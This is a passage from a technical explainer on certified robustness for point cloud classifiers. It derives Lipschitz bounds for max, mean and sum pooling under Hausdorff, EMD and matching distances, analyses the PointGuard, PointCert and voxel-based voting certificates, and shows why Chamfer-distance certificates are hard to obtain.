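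2. By the definition of the Hausdorff distance, Y has a point y whose distance from x is at most Hausdorff(X, Y).
3. The feature can't fall by more than L_k × Hausdorff(X, Y) between x and y.
4. The maximum over Y is at least h_k(y), so it is at most that much lower than u_k(X).

If u_k(Y) is larger, the same argument works with the clouds exchanged, but it uses the gaps in the other direction, so the bound needs the two-sided Hausdorff distance. For example, deleting a critical point can lower a pooled feature even though the one-sided distance from the changed cloud to the original is 0.

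The proof does not depend on the number of points. If L_k = 1, an attacker can add a million points within 0.02 of the chair's points, and the pooled feature will change by at most 0.02.

Combining all K features gives

‖u(X) − u(Y)‖ ≤ √(L₁² + … + L_K²) × Hausdorff(X, Y).

If the whole point network h has Lipschitz constant L, each feature's constant is at most L, so the square root is at most √K × L. Nikolentzos and Skianis prove the bound in this form. For K = 1,024 features, √K is 32.

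The factor √K is necessary in the worst case. Suppose each of the 1,024 features responds to its own small region and rises towards the centre of that region, and the cloud has one point in each region. If every point moves 0.001 closer to its centre, every pooled feature rises by 0.001 and the pooled vector moves by √1,024 × 0.001 = 0.032. Real features partly follow this pattern, since Qi and colleagues plotted where their trained features were large and found that different features responded to different parts of space.

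Simple point networks can have a much smaller factor. If h is one linear layer followed by a ReLU, L_k is at most the length of row k of the weight matrix. The matrix has three columns, one per coordinate, so the squared lengths of its rows add up to at most three times the square of its largest singular value. The factor is then √3 instead of 32, so it is worth computing a separate constant for each feature where possible.

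### Which pooling works with which distance

Nikolentzos and Skianis calculated the Lipschitz constants of max, mean and sum pooling under three distances. One is their matching distance, which adds up the distances between paired points under the best pairing, plus the distance of each unpaired point from the origin. The table gives the constants for pooling K features over N points.

| Pooling | Hausdorff | EMD | Matching distance |
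|---|---|---|---|
| Max | √K | N, for clouds of equal size | 1, for clouds of equal size |
| Mean | none | 1 | 1/N, for clouds of equal size |
| Sum | none | N, for clouds of equal size | 1 |

The constant for mean pooling under EMD follows from the transport plan. If Fᵢⱼ is the mass that travels from xᵢ to yⱼ, the difference between the two means is the sum of Fᵢⱼ × (xᵢ − yⱼ) over all pairs. The length of this sum is at most the sum of the lengths of its terms, which is the EMD. Similarly, the matching distance bounds the change in sum pooling.

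Max pooling also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the correspondence distance when the clouds are of equal size. Under the best pairing of their points, each pooled feature changes by at most the difference in that feature between the point that supplies the larger maximum and its partner. Summed over all features, the squared changes are at most the sum of the squared shifts.

Simple clouds on a line show why the other combinations fail. The clouds are based on the counterexamples by Nikolentzos and Skianis, with numbers filled in.

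| Pooling and distance | Clouds | Distance | Change after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, Hausdorff | {−0.5, 0.5, 0.505} and {−0.5, 0.5, −0.505} | 0.005 | 0.337 |
| Sum, Hausdorff | the same clouds | 0.005 | 1.01 |
| Mean, matching | {1, 0.01} and {1} | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| Max, matching | {−1, 0.01} and {−1} | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Max, EMD | 1,000 points, the largest of which rises by 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
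| Sum, EMD | 1,000 points, one of which moves by 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

In the Hausdorff and matching examples, the distance can shrink towards 0 while the change after pooling stays large, so no constant bounds the ratio of the change to the distance. In the EMD examples, that ratio grows only with the number of points. With sum pooling, however, limiting the number of points still gives no finite constant if the two clouds can differ in size. For example, {1} and {1, 1} have an EMD of 0, but their sums are 1 and 2.

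For max pooling, a limit on cloud size does help. If no cloud has more than M points, each point holds at least 1/M of the mass, so the EMD is at least the Hausdorff distance divided by M. Max pooling then has an EMD constant of at most √K × M. Nikolentzos and Skianis state their negative result for clouds of at most M points, but their counterexample requires more points as the proposed constant grows, so it rules out a constant only when cloud size has no fixed limit.

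Attention, another way to pool, takes a weighted average of the points' features, with weights that depend on the features. Nikolentzos and Skianis prove that some attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the three distances, even for clouds of equal size. In their example, one point stays at a large value c while the other moves from slightly above 0 to slightly below it, which changes the weights a little. If c = 100 and the other point moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the EMD is 0.1 but the output falls from 50.05 to 47.45. With c = 1, the same movement lowers the output by only 0.13. Computing the weights from distances instead of dot products gives one kind of self-attention a finite constant, but it doesn't do so here.

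The counterexample needs features that can be arbitrarily large. For clouds within a fixed sphere, this kind of attention with fixed parameters has a finite Lipschitz constant under EMD, because its output is a ratio of two averages that are each Lipschitz under EMD, and the denominator can't approach 0. Bounding the coordinates doesn't guarantee a finite constant under the Hausdorff distance, because attention that gives every point the same weight is mean pooling, which has no such constant.

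Multiplying the constants of h, the pooling layer and g gives a constant for the whole network. With sum pooling, this can fail when the clouds have different sizes. An extra point at the origin adds nothing to the matching distance, but the biases in h can map it to a nonzero vector. Nikolentzos and Skianis show that such networks may have no finite constant under the matching distance, and that they do have one if h has no biases.

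### Turning the bounds into radii

The rest is the standard margin argument, applied to a distance between point sets. With max pooling, and with L_h and L_g as the Lipschitz constants of the two networks,

Hausdorff radius = margin / (√2 × L_g × √K × L_h).

If both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin is 2, and there are 1,024 pooled features, the radius is 2 / (1.414 × 32) = 0.044. The certificate covers every cloud in which each point has moved by less than 0.044. It also covers adding any number of points within that distance of the original ones, and deleting points that have a surviving neighbour within that distance.

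The same network has a correspondence radius of 2 / 1.414 = 1.41, because max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under that distance. If all 1,024 points move by 0.044, the correspondence distance is 32 × 0.044, which is also 1.41, so both certificates allow the same uniform shift. The correspondence certificate is much stronger when only one point moves, because it allows that point to move by up to 1.41, but it does not cover added or deleted points.

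A Hausdorff radius of 0.044 would be a substantial guarantee compared with known attacks. The 36-point attack by Kim and colleagues changed the label predicted by an ordinary PointNet at an average Hausdorff distance of 0.0188. However, a radius of 0.044 would still be too small to cover a new scan of the same object. The Hausdorff distance between two random samples of 1,024 points from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 is typically about 0.18.

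The margin of 2 is an assumption, and the Lipschitz constraints make it harder to reach. For a chair and a lamp each to have this margin over the other's class, their pooled vectors must be at least 4 / 1.414 = 2.83 apart, a typical difference of 0.09 in each of the 1,024 features.

Measuring the pooled vector by its largest coordinate change would remove √K from the formula. If every point feature has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and no class score can change by more than the largest change in any pooled feature, the radius is half the margin. But this condition on the scores restricts g much more than the usual one. When g is linear, the absolute weights for each score must add up to at most 1, whereas the usual constraint limits only the sum of their squares, so the margins will tend to be smaller.

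For mean pooling, the formula is

EMD radius = margin / (√2 × L_g × L_h).

With the same margin of 2 and constants of 1, this gives 1.41, but no useful classifier could have a certified radius that large. Suppose the points of a chair and of a lamp lie 0.5 from the centre on average. The earth mover's distance between the two shapes is then at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, because the chair's points could all move to the centre and then out to the lamp's positions. A ball of radius 1.41 around the chair would therefore include the lamp, so the margin of a mean-pooled network with these constraints must be much smaller than 2.

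For a more realistic example, suppose the chair and the lamp are 0.3 apart in EMD. Their certified radii can then add up to at most 0.3, since otherwise some cloud between them would need both labels. A radius of 0.15 for each would require margins of about 0.21. This certificate would still hold if an attacker moved every point by just under 0.15, or moved 76 of the 1,024 points all the way across the sphere.

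Max pooling can also give a weak EMD certificate. For clouds of 1,024 points and a margin of 2, the certified radius is 2 / (1.414 × 1,024), or about 0.0014. Moving a single point by 1.41 is enough to reach that radius.

These formulas are for the plain PointNet. The complete version first multiplies the points by a 3 × 3 alignment matrix, which a smaller network computes from the whole cloud. That network also uses max pooling over 1,024 features, so the matrix changes by at most a constant L_A times the Hausdorff distance between the clean and perturbed clouds. If both clouds lie in the unit sphere and the clean cloud's matrix stretches distances by at most a factor of a, alignment multiplies their Hausdorff distance by at most a + L_A. With a = 1 and L_A = 32, the radius of 0.044 shrinks to 0.0013. The complete PointNet later aligns the features too, which reduces the provable radius again.

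### How loose the bounds are on ModelNet40

Nikolentzos and Skianis compared their bounds with trained networks. They used clouds of 100 points from ModelNet40 and networks with 64 pooled features, and put no limit on the Lipschitz constants during training. They then plotted the distance between two clouds against the distance between the network's outputs for all 4,950 pairs of 100 test clouds.

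No pair violated a bound, but some bounds were much closer to the observed changes than others. For the pooling layer alone, the bounds were tight for mean and sum pooling and relatively loose for max pooling. For networks with a linear layer on each side of the pooling layer, they were tight for mean pooling, relatively loose for sum pooling and very loose for max pooling. The max-pooling bound is √64 = 8 times as large for 64 features as for one because it allows for all 64 to change by the full Hausdorff distance at once, which is unlikely for two real objects.

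The comparison used pairs of different objects, whereas an attacker searches for the change to a cloud that moves the scores most, so the bound could be tighter under attack than these plots suggest. Nikolentzos and Skianis did not calculate certified radii or certified accuracy.

Max pooling had the highest accuracy, at 77.2%, compared with 63.4% for the mean and 60.1% for the sum. Nikolentzos and Skianis suggest that this may be because max pooling has a finite constant under all three distances when the clouds have equal size. This explanation is doubtful because a Lipschitz bound only ensures that similar clouds get similar features, not that different objects, such as a chair and a lamp, get different ones.

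They also added the point farthest from the origin in the whole dataset to each test cloud. This lowered the accuracy of the max-pooled network by 20.1 percentage points and that of the mean-pooled network by 2.0. When one point is added to a cloud of n points, the Hausdorff distance between the old and new clouds equals the added point's distance from its nearest neighbour. The EMD is at most the added point's average distance from the original points divided by n + 1, which is 101 here.

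After the point was added, the Hausdorff distance between the original and changed clouds was on average 2.63 larger than the average distance between objects of the same class. Two clouds in a sphere of radius 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so these clouds must have been on a different scale. The EMD between the original and changed clouds was 1.18 smaller than the average within the class. The added point therefore caused such a large change in Hausdorff distance that no realistic Hausdorff certificate would have covered it, though a moderate EMD certificate could have.

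Small changes to every element had the opposite effect in a test on film reviews, where each review is a set of word vectors. Adding random noise to every vector lowered the mean-pooled network's accuracy by 13.6 points and the max-pooled network's by 4.8.

### Why a Hausdorff certificate rules out the use of density

If a classifier's prediction for a chair is certified to a positive Hausdorff radius r, an attacker can copy every point of one leg a thousand times without changing the label, because the Hausdorff distance stays at 0. The attacker can instead add 100,000 different points within r of the points on the left armrest, and delete points elsewhere as long as each deleted point has a surviving neighbour within r. The certificate still covers the resulting cloud, even though almost all its points lie on or near one armrest.

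This argument holds for any type of network and any method of proving the certificate. If every cloud has a positive Hausdorff radius, the label can depend only on which locations contain points, not on how many points each contains. A classifier that uses density to distinguish some clouds therefore can't have a positive radius for all of them.

Max pooling meets this requirement automatically. Qi and colleagues relied on this when they turned images of handwritten digits into sets of 256 points. If an image had fewer than 256 bright pixels, they filled the set with copies of one point, which could not affect the maximum. The network's error rate was 0.78%, close to the 0.80% of an early convolutional network, so it could recognise the digits without using the number of copies.

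The guarantee does not hold if a point's features depend on the density of its neighbours. In their outlier test, Qi and colleagues gave one version of PointNet the local point density as an extra input. Copying points changes this input, so the proof for max pooling no longer applies. DGCNN has the same problem because it links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. If an attacker adds 20 copies of every point, each point's nearest neighbours can all be copies of itself, leaving the links with no information about the surrounding shape. The network may then change its label even though the Hausdorff distance is 0.

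Whether this is a drawback depends on the application. If uneven density comes only from the scanner, a classifier may do better by ignoring it. If density carries useful information, EMD is more suitable because it increases when mass moves from one part of the object to another.

Mean pooling respects EMD but can discard a lot of information. If the features are just the coordinates, the clouds {−1, 1} and {0, 0} have the same mean, although their EMD is 1. Amir and Dym (2025) designed an alternative, the Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein embedding. As Nikolentzos and Skianis describe it, the method projects the points onto random lines, forms the quantile function of the positions on each line, and samples a cosine transform of that function. The resulting vector has bounds on both sides:

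c × distance ≤ change in the vector ≤ C × distance,

where the distance is a Wasserstein distance, the family to which EMD belongs. A certificate uses only the upper bound, in the same way as for mean pooling. The lower bound ensures that different clouds don't end up with the same vector, which leaves g more to work with. Such an embedding can't give a Hausdorff certificate, because it must distinguish {0, 0, 0, 1} from {0, 1, 1, 1}.

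### No published Hausdorff radii found

Two searches of arXiv, including papers from 2025 and 2026, found neither a certified Hausdorff radius for a trained point cloud classifier nor a point cloud network trained with a Lipschitz constraint. This leaves no certified accuracies to compare with the worked example of 0.044, though relevant work may exist outside arXiv.

The closest published certificates cover other kinds of change. In November 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported radii for l2 changes. *PointCert* (2023) certifies against up to a certain number of added, deleted or modified points, with no limit on how far they move. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* covers transformations such as rotations.

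The tools for building a Lipschitz-constrained PointNet already exist for image networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies them to DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a category to every pixel. The method excludes attention-based architectures because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

A plain PointNet should be easier to constrain, since h and g consist mainly of linear layers and ReLUs, and the pooling layer's constant is known. It is not known how accurate the constrained network would remain. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* reports a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in point cloud networks, and the factor of √K makes large margins especially important.

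## Certificates that count changed points

A single point added far from a chair makes the Hausdorff distance so large that no realistic Hausdorff certificate covers it. But only one point has changed. Several certificates use this count as their measure of size. For two clouds X and Y, it is

count(X, Y) = max(|X|, |Y|) − |X ∩ Y|,

where |X| is the number of points in X, and X ∩ Y contains the points that both clouds have at exactly the same coordinates. The count is the smallest number of additions, deletions and modifications that turns one cloud into the other. A modification moves one point to any other place and counts once.

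This formula does not depend on the order of the rows, so the count is a permutation-invariant distance. It also does not depend on how far a point moves. For the cloud {0, 1, 2, 3}, the count is 1 whether the last point moves to 13, moves to 3.001, or disappears. Shifting the whole cloud by 0.001 gives a count of 4, the largest possible for a cloud of this size. The count is therefore a good measure for an attacker who fully controls a few points, but a poor one for sensor noise, which moves every point slightly.

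Unlike the Chamfer distance, the count satisfies the triangle inequality. It is the number of points in X missing from Y or the number in Y missing from X, whichever is larger. Any point of X missing from a third cloud Z is either missing from Y or is in Y but missing from Z, so the count from X to Z can't exceed the sum of the counts from X to Y and from Y to Z.

### PointGuard: voting over random subsets

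*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) introduced the first certificate of this kind. The method draws many random subsets of k points from the cloud, classifies each subset with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. If k is small and the attacker has changed only a few points, most subsets contain none of the changed points, so their labels stay the same.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k points from n. If an attacker modifies r of the n points, a random subset avoids all of them with probability

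C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

The network could return any label for the subsets affected by the attack. In the worst case, all of their votes switch from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the winner's lead by two votes, so the label is safe as long as the share of affected subsets is less than half the lead.

Additions and deletions do less damage. Adding points leaves every existing subset and its label unchanged, and only creates new subsets that may vote for the runner-up. Deleting points removes subsets but creates no new ones. The table gives the condition for each kind of change and the result for a cloud of n = 1,024 points, subsets of k = 16 and a vote gap of 0.8. A gap of 0.8 means, for example, that the winner receives at least 90% of the votes and the runner-up at most 10%.

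| Attacker may | Condition for a certificate of size r | Largest r in the example |
|---|---|---|
| modify points | 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) < gap / 2 | 31 |
| add points | C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1 < gap | 38 |
| delete points | 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) < gap | 97 |

With 31 modified points, a subset avoids all of them with probability 0.609, so the affected share is 0.391, just below the limit of 0.4. With 32, the affected share is 0.4006 and the certificate fails. Liu and colleagues also give a general condition for attackers who mix the three operations. In this example it also certifies up to 31 changed points, so a mixture is no more dangerous than modification alone.

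The exact vote shares can't be computed in practice, since a cloud of 1,024 points has about 6 × 10³⁴ subsets of 16. Liu and colleagues therefore classify 10,000 random subsets and calculate a lower bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on the runner-up's. All the bounds for a cloud hold simultaneously with 99.99% confidence. With 40 classes, even a unanimous vote guarantees a gap of only about 0.997 between the two shares, which is enough to certify the prediction against up to 42 modified points out of 1,024.

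### Why the bound can't be improved from votes alone

Liu and colleagues prove that their certified size is tight when only the bounds on the vote shares are known. If those bounds are consistent with one another, then for any larger r, some base classifier fits them but produces a tie or a different winner after some change of r points.

In the example with 32 modified points, such a classifier votes for the winner before the attack on every subset that contains at least one of the points to be modified. These subsets make up 40.06% of the total and are part of the winner's 90%. After the attack, the classifier votes for the runner-up on every subset that contains a replacement point, so the winner's share falls to 49.94% and the runner-up's rises to 50.06%.

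This classifier treats its input as a set, so its output doesn't depend on the order of the points. Knowing that the base network is a PointNet, which has the same property, therefore can't increase the certified size. Other facts about the network might, since a trained network is unlikely to react in this way to 32 particular points. Liu and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the classifier in future work.

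With 1,024 points and a gap of 0.8, the certified size falls from 31 for k = 16 to 15 for k = 32, 7 for k = 64 and 1 for k = 256. Doubling k roughly halves the certified size because each subset is about twice as likely to contain a changed point. But larger subsets are easier to classify, which raises accuracy and usually widens the gap. In the experiments, smaller values of k gave lower accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell to zero more slowly as the number of changed points grew. Training the base network on random subsets instead of whole clouds also helped substantially.

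The main test used ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, with PointNet as the base network and k = 16. PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% against 30 arbitrarily modified points, while an existing attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%. The formula requires a vote gap of at least 0.42 to certify a cloud against 30 modified points out of 2,048, so about 70% of the clouds were classified correctly with at least that gap.

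Liu and colleagues compared PointGuard's guarantee against deletions with the accuracy DUP-Net had reached under one attack. DUP-Net is a defence that removes outliers and has no certificate.

| Points deleted | DUP-Net, accuracy under one attack | PointGuard, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| 100 | 67.7% | 64.3% |
| 150 | 57.7% | 53.5% |

DUP-Net's accuracy figures under attack are only upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them, so PointGuard loses very little accuracy here by providing a guarantee.

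### PointCert: one group for each point

In PointGuard, every point belongs to many subsets. PointCert, the method introduced in *PointCert*, splits the cloud into m groups that don't overlap, classifies each group, and takes a majority vote. It works as follows:

1. Write the coordinates of a point as text and join them into one string.
2. Apply a hash function, which turns any string into a large whole number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. The experiments use MD5, a standard one.
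3. Divide the number by m. The remainder decides which group the point joins.
4. Classify every group that isn't empty and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

Each point's group must depend only on the point itself, as it does when the group is chosen by hashing the point's coordinates. Adding a point then leaves the others in their groups. If the groups were instead blocks of 25 consecutive rows, shuffling the rows would change every group even though the cloud had stayed the same. An attacker could also change every group by inserting one point in the first row, which would push every other point down by one and move a point across each boundary.

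An added or deleted point therefore affects one group. A modified point can affect two, because its new coordinates may put it in a different group from the old ones. Each affected group can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certified size is thus

- lead / 2, rounded down, for additions or deletions;
- lead / 4, rounded down, for modifications or any mixture.

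If the runner-up comes before the winner in the tie-breaking list, the lead counts as one vote smaller. Suppose 320 of 400 groups vote "chair", 50 vote "toilet", and "chair" comes first in the list. The lead of 270 certifies 135 added points, 135 deleted points or 67 modified ones. Even a unanimous vote of 400 groups certifies at most 200 additions or 100 modifications.

The guarantee is deterministic, meaning it has no probability of error. The hash function always produces the same groups, the network classifies all of them, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so nothing has to be estimated from a sample. The hash function doesn't need to be secret, because the bound allows for an attacker who can calculate it and aim each new point at a chosen group.

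Fixing the seed of PointGuard's random number generator would also make it deterministic. *PointCert* reports low certified accuracy for this version, because in the worst case one added point can influence every subset. Like PointGuard's bound, the bound for the hashed groups is tight, meaning that with one change more than the certified size, some base classifier would make the vote fail.

The number of groups involves the same trade-off as k. With fewer groups, each one has more points and is easier to classify, but one changed point affects a larger share of the votes. Using the first digits of each point's average coordinate as the hash gave lower certified accuracy than using MD5, because the groups differed more in size and a network is more likely to misclassify a group with very few points.

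### Three ways to train PointCert

Dividing a cloud of 10,000 points into 400 groups leaves an average of 25 scattered points per group, which a network trained on whole objects has trouble classifying. *PointCert* considers three arrangements between a company that trains the base network and a customer who uses it.

- **Scenario I.** The company trains the network on whole clouds, and the customer applies it directly to the groups.
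- **Scenario II.** The company splits each training cloud into groups by the same hash and trains the network on those.
- **Scenario III.** The company trains on whole clouds, but the customer puts a completion network in front of the classifier. It takes a group and fills in the rest of the object.

Certified accuracy was highest in Scenario II and lowest in Scenario I. The completion network in Scenario III trains on two losses. The first is the Chamfer distance between the completed cloud and the original, which adds the average unsquared nearest-point distances in both directions. The second is lower when the classifier labels the completed cloud correctly. Giving the second loss a small weight improved certified accuracy, but too large a weight produced clouds that no longer resembled the object. Customers who could only query the company's classifier first trained a copy of it, and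 did about as well as those with full access.

The comparison with other certificates used Scenario II on ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points. PointCert certified the correct label for 79% of the test clouds against arbitrary changes to 50 points. PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing certified 0%.

### What the two zeros mean

Both zeros follow from the settings, regardless of what the network learned. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters kept PointCert at its default of 400 groups and tuned the other two methods until their certified accuracy without an attack was similar to PointCert's. For PointGuard, this led to subsets of k = 256 points. When the cloud has 10,000 points, even a unanimous vote over such subsets certifies at most 26 modified points, so PointGuard could not certify 50.

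If PointGuard used subsets of k = 25 points, the average size of PointCert's groups, a gap of 0.8 would certify about 200 modified points. The same gap in PointCert, a lead of 320 votes out of 400, certifies 80. PointGuard's guarantee is therefore larger when subset sizes and votes are equal, partly because a modified point can affect two of PointCert's groups.

PointCert's advantage must therefore come from more decisive votes on small subsets. *PointCert* confirms that PointGuard tolerates more changed points when k is very small, but reports that PointGuard's accuracy without an attack is much lower than PointCert's at that setting. It attributes the lower accuracy to estimating vote shares by sampling. That explanation seems incomplete, since 10,000 samples estimate a vote share to within two or three percentage points. A random subset of 25 points should also be about as easy to classify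 as a hashed group of 25. Differences in how the base networks were trained may explain part of the accuracy gap.

The zero for Gaussian smoothing has another cause. Smoothing certifies an l2 radius, so one must convert the radius into a number of points. Liu and colleagues and *PointCert* use the same rule. If all points lie in a region of diameter D, moving one point adds at most D² to the squared Frobenius distance, and moving t points adds at most t × D². A certificate of radius R therefore covers

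t = R² / D², rounded down.

For ModelNet40, both use D = 2√3 ≈ 3.46, the diagonal of a cube with sides of length 2. The radius of 0.465 from the earlier smoothing example gives 0.465² / D² = 0.216 / 12 = 0.018, which rounds down to 0, so the certificate doesn't cover even one arbitrarily moved point. Using the diameter of the unit sphere, D = 2, gives 0.054, which also rounds down to 0.

No realistic amount of noise would let smoothing certify even one changed point. That takes a radius of 3.46, and with 10,000 noisy copies smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation of at least 1.08 in every coordinate, which is more than the radius of the object. The PointGuard experiments used σ = 0.5 and the PointCert experiments used σ = 0.25, so smoothing was bound to score zero in both comparisons. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that subsampling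 outperforms added noise for building provably robust classifiers holds only when a few points may move a long way. If every point moves by 0.01, the smoothing certificate of 0.465 covers the change, while a counting certificate would have to allow all 1,024 points to change.

*PointCert* also tested all three defences against attacks. PointCert usually had the highest accuracy, but PointGuard did better when attackers deleted thousands of points. PointGuard's subsets still contain k points each after deletion, whereas PointCert's groups shrink. The undefended network could lose much of its accuracy when an attacker added or modified a single point in a cloud of 10,000.

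### Clusters of any number of points

Some attacks add far more points than these certificates allow, but place them close together. For example, adding three clusters of 200 points each to a cloud of 1,024 brings it to 1,624. A random subset of 16 points then has only a 0.06% chance of containing no added points, so almost none of PointGuard's votes come from clean subsets.

*Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues) therefore samples regions of space instead of points. It divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and samples k of those that contain at least one point. The network classifies the points in the sampled voxels, and the vote proceeds as before. As the voxel size approaches zero, the method becomes PointGuard.

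The calculation is also the same as PointGuard's, except that it counts occupied voxels instead of points. Suppose a chair occupies 500 voxels, k is 16 and the vote gap is 0.8. The label is then safe if the attack affects at most 15 voxels, no matter how many points it puts into each.

The abstract states this certificate in terms of the cluster's radius, but the theorem counts affected voxels, so the radius has to be converted to a voxel count. A ball whose diameter is no larger than the side of a voxel can touch at most two voxels along each axis, or eight in total. With voxels of side 0.1, the certificate in the example covers one cluster of radius 0.05 with any number of points. It doesn't cover three such clusters in the worst case, where they touch 24 voxels.

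The proof by Denipitiyage and colleagues covers only voxels that were occupied before the attack, but a cluster beside the object will usually fill some empty ones. PointGuard's general theorem covers both cases if each occupied voxel and its contents are treated as a single item. A newly filled voxel is then an added item, and a voxel with extra points is a modified one. The theorem allows any mixture of the two, and the limit of 15 still holds in the example.

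Denipitiyage and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy. On ModelNet40, their defence with voxels of side 0.1 kept accuracy at about 75% as an attacker put more points into a single added ball, while PointGuard's accuracy levelled off at 45%. These attacks were designed against an undefended PointNet and didn't account for the voxel sampling. An attacker who spread the same points over many voxels might lower accuracy much further, and the theorem would give no guarantee against that attack.

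### Certified sizes in 2026

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no certificate for larger counts, although some may exist. The best results found are still the 69.7% for 30 modified points out of 2,048 (1.5% of the cloud) and the 79% for 50 out of 10,000 (0.5%). The second result covers more points but a smaller share of the cloud, and the two experiments trained their networks on different amounts of data, so the results don't show which method is better.

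The closest successor is FreqCert, a frequency-based voting method that Zhou and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. It targets l2 changes because, as they point out, PointGuard and PointCert can't certify small shifts of all the points. However, FreqCert can't easily certify a number of changed points, because it chooses its slices from a graph of the whole cloud, and one added point can alter that graph and therefore many slices. Hashing each point separately prevents this.

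Some recent attacks change far more points than a limit of 30 or 50 would cover. *Less Is More* (2025), which proposes an attack that changes few points, reports how many points three older attacks change at a 100% success rate. The figures are 670, 957 and 1,003 on ModelNet40 and 762, 933 and 1,019 on ScanObjectNN. Sparse attacks come much closer to the certified range. Kim and colleagues' attack moved an average of 36 out of 1,024 points to fool an ordinary PointNet, and PointGuard with k = 16 can certify up to 42 changed points if its vote is unanimous.

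## What a Chamfer certificate would have to cover

Five searches of arXiv and two of the wider web, which included papers from 2025 and 2026, found no certificate stated in Chamfer distance, although one may exist. The point cloud certificates they found cover l2 changes, deformations such as rotations, or changes to a limited number of points. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) certifies image classifiers against a transport distance like the EMD. A similar certificate for point clouds would not cover every change within a Chamfer budget of the same size, because the Chamfer distance never exceeds the EMD and can be far smaller.

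Robustness under the Chamfer distance is hard to certify because adding a few distant points to a cloud increases the average only slightly, and adding copies of existing points doesn't increase it at all. The derivations below are original unless a source is named.

### What a budget of 0.01 allows

Suppose a cloud has n points and the attacker can't change that number. The attacker moves one point a distance D straight away from the object, so that the nearest point in the original cloud is its old position. The average distance from the changed cloud to the original is then D/n. In the other direction, the average is at most D/n, because the moved point is D away from its old position. The Chamfer distance is therefore D/n.

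For 1,024 points, a Chamfer budget of 0.01 allows the nearest-neighbor distances to total at most 10.24. An attacker can move ten points by 1 each or one point by 10, since 10 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0098. A distance of 10 is five times the diameter of the sphere around the object.

Neither radius worked out earlier covers the ten points. Their correspondence distance is at least √10 ≈ 3.16, while the Gaussian smoothing example certified a radius of 0.465. Their Hausdorff distance is 1, while the max-pooling example certified a radius of 0.044.

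The Hausdorff certificate implies a tiny Chamfer certificate. For clouds of at most 1,024 points, the Hausdorff distance is at most 1,024 times the Chamfer distance, so a Hausdorff radius of 0.044 guarantees a Chamfer radius of 0.000043. The 36-point attack by Kim and colleagues had an average Chamfer distance more than three times that radius.

Real attacks exploit the averaging in the Chamfer distance. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) describes an attack with a hard limit of 30 centimetres on the one-sided Chamfer distance. The attack moved only a few points, but moved them a long way. On an object with 100 points, this limit would allow five points to move six metres each.

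Sources disagree on whether the Chamfer distance is sensitive to outliers. *Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geometry* (2025) says averaging reduces their impact, and Wen and colleagues call the effect of a few outliers negligible, but *GeoCD* (2025) lists sensitivity to outliers as a limitation. The answer depends partly on what the outliers are compared with and on whether the formula squares the gaps between nearest points. In a cloud of 1,024 points, one outlier at distance 1 counts for a twentieth as much as shifting every point by 0.02 if the gaps are unsquared, but more than twice as much if they are squared. Squaring limits how far a single point can move within a given Chamfer distance, but an average squared gap of 0.0001 still allows one point to shift by 0.32, or every point to shift by 0.01.

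### If the attacker can add any number of points

A chair and a lamp have 1,024 points each, and the lamp's points are on average 0.3 from the nearest point of the chair. A max-pooling network labels both correctly. The following steps show that at least one of them has a Chamfer radius of zero:

1. Make k copies of every point of the chair, and add the lamp once.
2. Every chair point has an exact copy in the new cloud, so the average gap from the chair is 0. In the other direction, the copies have gaps of 0 and the lamp's points have gaps of 0.3 on average. The Chamfer distance from the chair is therefore 0.3 / (k + 1), which is 0.01 for k = 29 and 0.001 for k = 299.
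3. Max pooling ignores copies, so the network gives this cloud the same label as the chair and the lamp together.
4. Now make k copies of the lamp and add the chair once. As k grows, the Chamfer distance from the lamp also tends to 0, and the network again gives the label of the two objects together.

That label can't be both "chair" and "lamp". Whichever object has a different label can be changed at an arbitrarily small Chamfer distance.

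The argument works for any two clouds with different labels, so all clouds with a positive Chamfer radius must share one label. Such clouds exist for a network that returns "occupied" if any point lies inside a certain box, and "empty" otherwise. If one of a cloud's n points lies 0.1 inside the box, every cloud within a Chamfer distance of less than 0.1/n still has a point in the box. A cloud labelled "empty" has a radius of zero, because an attacker can add one point inside the box and then add copies of the other points until the average distance is as small as needed.

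For other classifiers, the argument must also assume that copying points does not change the label. A preprocessing step that keeps only one point per location gives any classifier this property. Without this assumption, both clouds can have a positive radius. Suppose a classifier on the line returns A if the average of the points is below 1.5, and B otherwise. In any cloud within Chamfer distance r of {0, 1}, the average distance from a point to the nearer of 0 and 1 is at most r, so the average of the points is at most 1 + r. The cloud {0, 1} therefore has a radius of 0.5, and by the same reasoning so does {2, 3}.

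But this depends on the clouds being well separated. If a chair and a lamp share even one point, no classifier can give both a positive Chamfer radius. An attacker can combine the two clouds and add many copies of the shared point. Each copy is at distance 0 from both objects, so the copies lower the new cloud's average distance to each. About 28,700 copies bring the new cloud within 0.01 of the chair, and also within 0.01 of the lamp if the chair's points are on average 0.3 from the lamp. With more copies, the attacker can bring the cloud as close to both objects as they like, but the classifier can give it only one label.

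If the closest points of the two objects are δ apart, the attacker can put the copies anywhere on the line between those points, so the two Chamfer radii add up to at most δ. Objects scaled to the same sphere often overlap, so δ will often be small.

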